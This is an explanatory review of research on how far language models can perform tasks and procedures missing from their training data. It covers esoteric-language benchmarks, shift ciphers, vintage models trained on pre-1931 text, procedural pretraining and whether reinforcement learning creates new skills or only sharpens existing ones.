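Instead of writing Brainfuck or Befunge-98 directly, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the code, an approach called metaprogramming. The prompt did not suggest this. Python lets an agent name a memory location and reuse a function that carries a digit, while in Brainfuck it has to keep track of both by counting symbols. To add two integers, Opus first submitted handwritten Brainfuck, which failed, and then wrote a generator whose output passed every test.

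When Sharma and colleagues forbade generators, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus's fell from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 did nearly as well with generators written in JavaScript or Rust as with Python ones, and Opus kept most of its gain. The agents did best when they could turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, so common training data still seems to have contributed to their success. But even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved far more than the five problems it had solved with its best prompting strategy, so part of the improvement apparently also came from running and revising programs freely and drawing on saved work.

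Written advice to build a generator helped weaker agents little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the advice, but 64 with a small library of helper code that contained no solutions. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10 in every condition, and unlimited use of the interpreter didn't help it much. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could apparently use the helper code but not reliably write it themselves.

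The six agents scored within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from popular Python projects, but their averages in the esoteric languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest of these averages, although it scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

Because these models' training data are secret, the high scores don't show that the agents learned the languages from nothing. The next section covers models whose data are known to lack a subject. Many older examples of uneven ability also no longer apply to newer models. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, not a controlled comparison of common and rare forms.

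### Is the rare form harder in itself?

A rare form of a task may also take more steps, break into awkward tokens or offer less feedback. If so, we can infer little about training data from a low score.

EsoLang-Bench is especially open to this objection. Adding two integers takes one line of Python, but Opus's successful Brainfuck program for the same problem was about 24,500 characters long. The perfect scores in Python and JavaScript show that the problems are easy, but not that the esoteric languages are easy to use, and their inventors designed several of them to be difficult. Sharma and Chopra reply that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries, so difficulty alone should not push scores into single digits. But proving a theorem is difficult in a different way from keeping track of thousands of unnamed symbols, so the comparison isn't close.

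The number of repositories doesn't predict the scores well either. Sharma and Chopra count Befunge-98 among the better-represented languages and Whitespace among the scarcer ones, but Whitespace has more repositories. They acknowledge that a causal test would need to vary the amount of training on an artificial language of controlled complexity. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with word problems in the experiment described earlier. They changed only how often a setting appeared in pretraining, and this determined whether a skill carried over to that setting.

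Awkward tokens seem to explain less of this gap. McCoy and colleagues tested their models on spelling and found that the models could spell their tokens well enough for the cipher tasks to be reasonable. Sharma and Chopra checked that current models' tokens can represent a valid Whitespace program exactly. The models' mistake was adding visible text, such as an English introduction or formatting marks, even when told not to. An agent can avoid this by writing a script that produces the invisible characters, which probably helps explain how GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100% in Whitespace.

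The cipher experiments match the difficulty of common and rare forms much more closely. GPT-4 handled shifts of 1 and 3 but failed at 2, so the pattern can't be explained just by small shifts being easier to count. Rot-13 has a special advantage because shifting forwards and backwards by 13 gives the same result, so a model can't go wrong by choosing the wrong direction. But GPT-4 also did well on shifts of 1 and 3, which lack that advantage. The base arithmetic has a similar control, because bases 9 and 11 lie on either side of the familiar base ten. Longer lists are harder to count, but GPT-4's counting accuracy tracked how common the correct number is in text (a correlation of 0.84) more closely than how large it is (0.70).

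Some experiments keep the task fixed and change only the probability of the answer. McCoy and colleagues, for example, compared likely and unlikely messages in the same cipher. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a variation in which the model must name the shift used to encode a string of random letters. Every shift is equally plausible because the string contains no message, so any consistent preference for one shift must come from the model.

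The 15 puzzle and the edited brainteasers provide the clearest evidence, because their rare versions are easier than the common ones. If difficulty were the main cause, the models should have done better on the rare versions. Bhatia's model also used a single token for each tile, so tokenisation can't explain its failure. It was a small model with very narrow training, though, and a model trained on more varied text might have learned to recognise a finished puzzle from other text.

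People also do worse on unfamiliar forms of a task. Someone who adds fluently in base ten will probably be slower and make more mistakes in base nine. Sharma and Chopra didn't measure how well people do on their benchmark. One of them solved most of the problems using only the documentation, but with an interpreter to check each attempt. Those conditions were closer to the agents' in June than to a model's single attempt in March. A person decoding a shift of 12 would normally write the alphabet down, while the models in the original cipher tests had to answer directly. So these comparisons don't show that unfamiliar forms hurt models' performance more than people's. The difference is clearer in the 15 puzzle, since a person who can solve a thoroughly scrambled board will also recognise one that is already solved.

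## Can a model carry out procedures that its training data never contained?

A model can carry out some procedures that its training data never contained, if it can build them from steps it has already learned. Where researchers know what the data lacked, models have had modest success, and examples in the prompt or further training usually supplied much of what was missing. The most impressive successes come from models whose training data are secret, so outsiders can't check how much of the work was new to the model.

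### Models trained only on old text

The surest way to keep a subject out of a model's data is to use only text written before the subject existed. Python did not exist in 1931, so a model trained only on text from before that year can't have learned any Python, provided the documents are dated correctly. Researchers call models trained this way vintage models.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion weights. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text that includes some code.

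They then tested a series of such pairs, trained with different amounts of computation, on a set of short Python exercises called HumanEval. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts per exercise. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, although they improved slowly with scale. All of their correct solutions were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

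The most interesting solution involves a shift cipher, like those in the previous section. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. If the letters a to z have the numbers 0 to 25, the two functions are

encode(x) = (x + 5) mod 26

decode(x) = (x − 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. The model copied the first function and changed the plus sign to a minus sign. It didn't have to deal separately with the start of the alphabet, because Python's remainder takes care of that. The letter b is number 1, for example, and 1 − 5 is −4, which Python turns into 22, the number of the letter w.

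One solution is weak evidence for Levine and colleagues' suggestion that the model understood inverse functions, though they may be right. The line of code contains only a few symbols that a model could sensibly change, and an exercise counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 100 attempts. The idea that subtraction undoes addition is also much older than 1931. Only the notation was new to the model, and the prompt included examples of it.

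Missing code is the obvious reason the vintage models did worse at Python, but the twins' data differ in other ways too. The developers warn on the project's talkie-lm code page that the two collections cover different subjects as well as different periods. Old text also has to come from scans of printed pages, and the software that reads them makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on machine-read old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Even so, the 1930 model came close to its twin on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy. It did worse on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

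Some modern text also got into the training data, through documents with wrong dates and through later introductions or footnotes in old books. As a result, the model has knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks make Levine and colleagues' description of vintage models as "contamination-free by construction" too strong. A little text about computers may have got in as well, though the poor Python results suggest that it wasn't much. The chat version was also exposed to modern language in post-training, which used Claude models as judges and conversation partners.

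*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a second vintage model with an earlier cutoff. The researchers trained its 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of which came from books in Harvard's library. They filtered the text strictly, but the model still contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both facts to journals that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. The library's records dated each series by its first year, so the filter let the later volumes through.

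They also measured how much had leaked by asking several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and some correct detail for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 after it. Even when the year didn't have to be right, it showed knowledge of only 0.9% of the later events. Leaks of facts therefore seem to be rare, but this kind of test can't detect leaked skills or attitudes.

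TypewriterLM is weak by current standards. It scored 27.9% on the harder of two school science tests, close to the roughly 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so it provides little evidence about reasoning. It is more useful for showing how much the wording of a test matters. Luo and colleagues started with HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed questions that depend on modern life and had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the rest in the style of the 1800s, keeping the difficulty the same. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

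| Model | Training text | Modern wording | 1800s wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | modern | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | modern | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | before 1931 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

The modern models got worse and the two oldest vintage models got better, while talkie's small change was not statistically significant. A vintage model that fails a modern test may therefore have some of the skill but fail because of the test's language. This could also be true of failures on the Python exercises, whose instructions are in the English of modern programmers.

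Larger vintage models could give clearer results. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training a model at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which should be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### Teaching a 1930 model to repair software

A vintage model can also learn a modern skill through fine-tuning. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo fine-tuned both talkie base models on the same 100,000 records of an agent working on software problems. He published the resulting models as *talkie-1930-coder* and *talkie-web-coder* under the account name ricdomolm. He then tested both on 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which require a model to explore an existing Python project by typing commands and change the code so that the project's tests pass.

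The 1930 model solved an average of 4.48% of the problems, and the web twin solved 5.75%. Both scores are low compared with those from *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025), an earlier project by the same researcher that fine-tuned two small Qwen 3 models on 400,000 similar records.

| Model | Weights | Agent records | Problems solved in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930-coder | 13 billion | 100,000 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 of 446 | 4.48% |
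| talkie-web-coder | 13 billion | 100,000 | 31, 23, 23 of 446 | 5.75% |
| Qwen 3 4B, before this training | 4 billion | none | | 4.0% |
| mini-coder-1.7b | 1.7 billion | 400,000 | | 18.6% |
| mini-coder-4b | 4 billion | 400,000 | | 26.8% |

The two talkie models' averages differ by fewer than six problems per run. The model cards give ranges of ±0.69 percentage points for the 1930 model and ±1.04 for the twin, which match the standard deviations between runs. The ranges overlap, and about half of the gap comes from the one run in which the twin solved 31 problems. These figures are compatible with no difference, but also with the twin solving 50% more problems. They don't include variation from repeating the fine-tuning, because each card covers a single trained model.

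Both scores are so close to zero that the gap of about one percentage point could hide a large difference in ability. The result therefore doesn't show that a model loses little when its training data leaves out everything ever written about computers. A test on which both models solved a fifth or half of the problems would separate them much better.

The mini-coder results suggest that earlier training can matter a lot. A Qwen model with less than a third as many weights scored 26.8% after similar fine-tuning. But the Qwen models had different pretraining, four times as many agent records and a slightly different set of test problems, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from each.

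Most importantly, the 1930 model's data now included code. If its records were about as long as those for mini-coder, they came to roughly 1.4 billion tokens. That is only about half a percent of what the model had processed in pretraining, but it is a lot of Python, command lines and error messages. The experiment therefore can't show that a model can repair software without learning from examples. It does show that nineteenth- and early twentieth-century prose gives a model enough general skill to learn something about software repair from demonstrations. Each test problem also required the model to repair a particular project without being given a worked solution.

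### Skills learned from unlike data

Training data may help a model with tasks that the data doesn't resemble, which is partly why developers often include code in pretraining. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) compares models pretrained on different proportions of code and ordinary text. In one set of runs, code replaced some of the text, and in another it was added to a fixed amount of text. More code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks with structured answers, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula, but it could reduce performance on tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world. Code seems to teach skills that carry over to other structured material, but it doesn't make up for missing facts.

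Training a model on meaningless symbols can help it learn a later task. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on sequences produced by simple rules, such as correctly nested brackets. They then trained the models on a recall task, in which a model reads 30 pairs of markers and values, followed by one of the markers again, and has to give the matching value. Models that had started with brackets reached 98% accuracy, compared with 10% for models that had not.

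The two tasks have no content in common, but they probably share a step. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to look back and find which earlier bracket is still open, and to answer the recall question it has to find the right earlier marker. Jiang and colleagues tested some simpler explanations. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the symbols in the rule-based sequences, which destroyed the pattern but kept the same symbols. It also disappeared when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, so it did not come just from starting with weights of a suitable size.

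A small amount of rule-based data also made ordinary pretraining more efficient in larger models, with up to 1.3 billion weights. They reached the same loss with 55% of the usual amount of text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested whether this holds at larger scales in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). They trained models of three sizes on interleaved brackets for 500 steps, then on one of four ordinary training mixes. In nine of the twelve combinations, the average score on a set of standard tests rose by at least 0.6 points. There was still a gain in a model with 7 billion weights.

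Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent support for earlier researchers' hypothesis that brackets help because they resemble the nested structure of grammar. The gains appeared only with warm-up tasks that improved a model's ability to retrieve something from much earlier in the text, which fits the explanation for the recall task. Warming up models with ordinary text instead hardly changed scores, so the extra training steps weren't responsible for the gains. With the Olmo 3 mix, however, a model with 1 billion weights lost half a point, and one with 3 billion gained nothing.

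Models may learn more from richer rules. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a small model on step-by-step derivations in formal logic. It reached 80% accuracy on 17 language tasks after 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than a model without this start, and it finished at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the other model. Starting with simple procedures such as sorting gave 76.8%, slightly worse than starting with ordinary text. However, Cheng and colleagues kept only the tasks on which at least one of the models with a symbolic start had reached 80%, which favours such models.

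These models all went on to learn from ordinary text, but *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes one, PFLM, that did not. PFLM has 300 million weights, and its training data contained no words of any real language. Each training sequence came from a newly generated random process, so PFLM could predict the rest of a sequence only by working out the pattern from the earlier part. Given the start of a real text, it learned to predict what came next without any change to its weights. It also compressed source code, speech and four other kinds of data better than gzip, a widely used compression program.

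One of the number sequences used to test PFLM marks each whole number as prime or not prime. After a million symbols, PFLM needed 0.28 bits to encode each new symbol, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that uses only how common primes are at that point. Ruling out even numbers would reduce that predictor's figure to about 0.30 bits, and also ruling out multiples of three would reduce it to about 0.25. PFLM's score is therefore about what we would expect from a model that has learned the simplest repeating patterns, and is far from what a test for prime numbers would achieve. PFLM did no better than guessing on the digits of π.

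*Learning to Learn a Language* adds that PFLM "has not learned a language". It predicts text from regularities in the passage so far, with no knowledge of what the words mean. The random sequences also shared some statistical features with real text, such as a few very common symbols and many rare ones. Even so, PFLM is strong evidence that a model can handle kinds of sequences its data did not contain. It learned from its training data how to find patterns in a prompt.

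### Tracing answers to the documents behind them

In the experiments above, researchers changed the training data and observed the effect. They can also take an existing model and look for the documents that contributed most to a particular answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues did this for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They estimated how much each document in a 2.5-billion-token sample of the pretraining data had raised or lowered the probability of the models' answers. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

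Each factual question mostly depended on its own set of documents, and the answer often appeared in the most influential ones. The same documents tended to be influential across many mathematical questions of the same type. Many of these documents showed how to solve such a problem, with a formula or a piece of code, but they rarely contained the answers or the results of intermediate steps.

A small example shows why we would expect this. The slope of the line through the points (2, 3) and (6, 11) is (11 − 3)/(6 − 2), or 2. A document that states the general formula,

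slope = (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁)

helps with this question and with every other pair of points. A document that gives the height of a mountain helps only with questions about that mountain. This may be one reason why rare facts depend so heavily on how often they appear, while a model can apply a common procedure to numbers that were never in its data.

The sample was only a small part of the pretraining data, so answers could have appeared in documents that Ruis and colleagues didn't examine. Their method also estimates each document's influence rather than measuring it by retraining the model. But the comparison with factual questions is still informative, because it used the same sample and method for both. The results are evidence against the view that models only look up stored answers. They also support the weak form of the claim about training data, since the models relied on documents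 that demonstrated the procedure.

### Combining known skills in the prompt

Many new procedures are combinations of old ones. No training set can contain all the possible combinations, so a model that could combine skills freely could carry out many procedures that its data never contained. But Qu's small model could not combine two operations that it had learned separately.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examples in the prompt can help, using 12 open models and nine combined tasks. In one task, a star before two words means the model should replace each word with its opposite, and a hash sign after them means it should swap their order.

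| What the example shows | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | `* Dry Lie` | Wet Stand |
| Swap | `Sad Less #` | Less Sad |
| Both | `* Eager Proud #` | Humble Listless |
| The test question | `* Rich Humble #` | Proud Poor |

The models could already name opposites and swap words, but they had to learn from the prompt what the symbols meant and that both instructions applied at once. More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the single skills usually made the models worse. When the number of examples for each single skill rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of one Llama model with 13 billion weights fell by 7.5%.

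The models often failed by carrying out only one of the two instructions, such as giving the opposites without swapping them. This mistake became more common as the prompt filled up with examples of opposites. The models seem to have matched the question to whichever kind of example was most frequent, even though the question combined two kinds. A prompt can therefore create the same bias towards frequent patterns that a training set does.

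Writing out the intermediate steps in the combined examples did not reliably solve the problem. Liu and colleagues had more success when they rewrote each single-skill example as a two-step example with one step marked as missing, which showed where each skill belonged in the longer procedure. The models apparently had the skills and could combine them, but needed help to work out how the skills fitted together.

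These were open models with at most 70 billion weights, and most came out in 2023 or 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about the best current systems. The agents that wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code combined skills without any hint, but they could also run and correct their programs, while Liu and colleagues' models had to answer straight away. Examples of combined tasks in the fine-tuning data made a large difference in Qu's experiment, and reinforcement learning may be another way to teach models to combine skills.

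### New proofs in mathematics

AI's mathematical results in 2026 went far beyond small puzzles. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with extensive help from AI, proved that it can also happen without an outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao describes their result in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

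No model's training data could have contained the proofs, because nobody had found them yet. If the strong claim means that a model can only reproduce complete solutions from its data, OpenAI's proof refutes it. The more testable version from the first section is about whole procedures. A long new proof also looks like a counterexample to that version, because it combines known kinds of steps in an order that nobody had used before.

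It is not a well-controlled counterexample, though, because OpenAI's training data are secret and people disagree about where the method came from. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, people may have supplied the central idea, which the agents then turned into a full proof. That would still be an impressive new procedure, but it would be weaker evidence that models can find a new approach without help. Buckmaster and Alpöge's own proof raises a similar question, because they worked on it alongside the AI.

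The number of agents matters too. A model that succeeds at a difficult step once in 10,000 attempts would look incapable of it in any normal test, but at least one of 10,000 independent attempts would probably succeed. This kind of search works unusually well in mathematics because a computer can check formal arguments and reject the ones that fail. If the agents could check intermediate steps this way, they could build on the rare successes. The proof shows what a large system of models, search and checking can do, which may be well beyond what one model can do reliably.

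The agents were also working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which mathematicians have published on for many decades. A model trained on scientific papers would almost certainly have learned from partial results, useful inequalities and ways of constructing special solutions. The training data contained many of the proof's methods but not the finished proof, which fits the weak form of the claim. A stricter test would require a method with no precedent in the data, but it is hard to say what would qualify, since human mathematicians also build most new proofs from known techniques.

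### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would deal with the problem of secret data. As Levine and colleagues describe it, the test is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. No document from before 1911 contained the theory, and we know the right answer. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests with inventions from after 1930, such as Sikorsky's helicopter, Turing's theoretical computing machine and xerography, a photocopying process.

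Much of the material needed for general relativity already existed in 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had noticed in 1907 that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. Mathematicians could describe curved spaces, and astronomers knew of a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein still needed several more years, and help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, to combine these ideas. A model that passed the test would therefore have combined known ideas in a new way, as the Navier–Stokes proof also required. Here, though, researchers could examine the whole training set and see exactly which of those ideas it contained.

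Current vintage models are far too weak. TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is close to the right date, does little better than chance on difficult school science questions, and talkie can write only the simplest programs. A failure by either would be stronger evidence of the model's small size and poor data than of the limits of learning from text. Both models were also trained almost entirely on English text, while much of the relevant physics and mathematics appeared in German, French and Italian. A fair test would require training on those papers with their equations intact, but scanning software often has trouble with anything but simple layouts.

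Leaks are a more serious threat here than in the Python test. A few stray mentions of Python would not teach a model to program, but a single paragraph from a 1920 journal could reveal the central idea that gravity is a curvature of space and time. Luo and colleagues found this kind of leak, from later volumes of journals with early starting dates. The people running the test could also give away the hardest part by asking the model whether gravity might be a matter of geometry. And if they let it propose thousands of theories and then picked the one that matched Einstein's, they would be using knowledge that nobody had in 1911. The model would instead have to choose its own best theory using only the evidence available at the time.

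## Does reinforcement learning create capabilities or bring out existing ones?

Reinforcement learning can both create capabilities and bring out existing ones, depending largely on what the model can already do. If a model occasionally solves a kind of problem, reinforcement learning mostly makes it succeed more often. If the problems are slightly too hard for it, reinforcement learning can teach it to combine familiar steps into solutions that it almost never found before. If the model never solves those problems or easier ones like them, it learns nothing. Many of the studies that seem to contradict one another used problems that differed in how hard they were for the model being trained.

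### Why training needs some successful attempts

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, describe a version of reinforcement learning that closely resembles ordinary fine-tuning. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. It equals the sum of the probabilities π(y) that the model gives to each correct response y:

p = Σ π(y), over all correct responses y

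Training tries to raise log p. The gradient, which determines how each weight moves, works out as

∇ log p = Σ (π(y) / p) × ∇ log π(y), over all correct responses y

The fraction π(y)/p is the share of the model's correct responses that are y, so the gradient is an average over the model's own correct responses. Supervised fine-tuning does the same calculation with example responses from another source.

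Training treats the model's correct attempts as demonstrations, and the updated model makes the next round of attempts. A model therefore learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, as the first section explained.

With N attempts per problem, a problem's expected influence on training is proportional to pass@N, so a problem that the model almost never solves has almost no influence. Long procedures can be this hard even when the model gets most of the steps right. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, independently, completes the whole procedure in 12% of attempts. At 60% per step, it completes the procedure about once in 27,000 attempts.

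Successes on one problem can also help with others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. A model that learns to solve two-step problems may begin to solve three-step problems it had always failed. Reinforcement learning can therefore lead to solutions the original model would almost never have produced. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

### The case that it mostly amplifies

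In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. Tests of programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

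Researchers call it sharpening when pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k stays flat or falls. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. If training makes it always solve one problem and never solve the other, both figures become 50%. The trained model succeeds ten times as often on average, but it can no longer solve one of the problems. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

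Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The base model had answered 25 of these questions correctly, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one correct line of reasoning. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

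Yue and colleagues then asked whether the trained model's solutions would have surprised the base model. They measured this with perplexity, which for a response of T tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token | the text before it))

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had a perplexity as low as that of the base model's own more typical responses. This suggests that training selected kinds of reasoning the base model was already likely to produce. But the comparison covered only two problems, with 16 responses from each model.

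Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised pass@k at every number of attempts tested, apparently by supplying solutions that the base model had lacked. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might produce new reasoning.

When a model's pretraining data are secret, researchers can't trace the behaviour that reinforcement learning amplifies back to its source. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights, on general mathematical text mixed with different proportions of question-and-answer datasets. Reinforcement learning amplified one of the patterns that a model had learned from this mix and suppressed the others. The choice of pretraining data had thus determined which patterns were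 available to amplify. Even so, reinforcement learning on easy word problems also improved scores on harder mathematics that wasn't part of that training.

### The case that it adds

A better test for new capabilities uses tasks that the base model can almost never do. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks built from 25 functions that change a string of letters. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying both turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so a model couldn't guess what they did from their names.

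The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time. The model worked through examples with a function's code in view, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the code removed. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of the others. The model saw the functions' names but not their code, and its reward depended only on the final string.

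| Training after the single functions | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | about 30% | about 15% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on correct attempts at pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | not given here |

The model therefore improved on combinations longer than any it had practised. Before this training, it ignored the combination and dealt with only one function in more than half of its responses to three-function problems. Afterwards it never made that mistake, and most of its errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

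On five-function problems, the earlier model fell further behind as the number of attempts increased, from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. On one- and two-function problems, the gap shrank, as in Yue and colleagues' results. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier researchers saw only sharpening because they had tested skills that the base models already had.

The poor result from repeated fine-tuning is surprising because Song and colleagues' derivation makes reinforcement learning look almost identical to it. But Yuan and colleagues' reinforcement learning drew new attempts after each small update, and it made failed attempts less likely as well as making successful ones more likely. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report a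 similar gap between the methods in a small model whose pretraining data they knew completely. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts, while fine-tuning on correct attempts helped early and then levelled off.

The string experiment is close to the controlled counterexample called for in the first section. The model carried out three-function procedures that never appeared whole in its data, since the function names were new and the test combinations were absent from training. A defender of the strong claim could reply that the real procedure is the more general one of evaluating the inner function and passing the result to the outer one. Llama's pretraining data contained plenty of code that does this. On that reading, the model learned to apply an old procedure to new functions, which is still useful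 but less original.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Practice with strings raised accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from about 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned the game's basic skills, but a model without those skills failed completely.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown by representing each solution as a tree of operations. After reinforcement learning, models had learned to reuse smaller calculations: they solved problems with more numbers than they had practised and used tree shapes that were new to them. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and they remained weak when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

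Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, looked for new capabilities much earlier in training. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved during pretraining. On the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. But some runs on copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the reported figures come from the runs that worked.

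Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained copies raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning after it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this sharpening occurs because fine-tuning has already trained the model on solutions, leaving little to discover.

This can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also skipped supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning still sharpened them. Their Qwen models may have seen many similar solutions during pretraining, which would have had the same effect as fine-tuning. The number of attempts also matters. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the base model often needed more than 32 attempts to move ahead, so some of the gains in pass@32 might disappear at pass@256.

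### Problems just beyond the training range

Zhang, Neubig and Yue brought these results together by controlling every stage of training. They used models with 100 million weights and generated arithmetic word problems from networks of quantities. For example, a problem might give the number of elephants and how many more lions than elephants there are, so the model has to calculate the number of lions before it can add up all the animals. The researchers could set the exact number of operations and check every step.

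In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The model could solve nearly all problems of this size within 128 attempts. It occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20. They then applied reinforcement learning to copies of the model, using 200,000 problems from a different range for each copy: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

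On the familiar problems, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range of problems the copy had practised on. On harder problems, practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 within that range and beyond it. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. Practice problems that were too easy or too hard worked less well.

Zhang and colleagues call the best range of difficulty the model's "edge of competence". They recommend choosing problems that a model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and retesting the model as it improves. Problems that were once too hard can then become useful for practice. Repeating this process could eventually take a model far beyond its starting point, even though each round needs some successes.

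Their second experiment, described in the first section, tested whether reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a setting that had appeared only in the simplest pretraining problems. Reinforcement learning failed to do so when that setting made up 0.1% or less of pretraining, but succeeded at 1%. Exposure above that level raised pass@128 by up to 60%.

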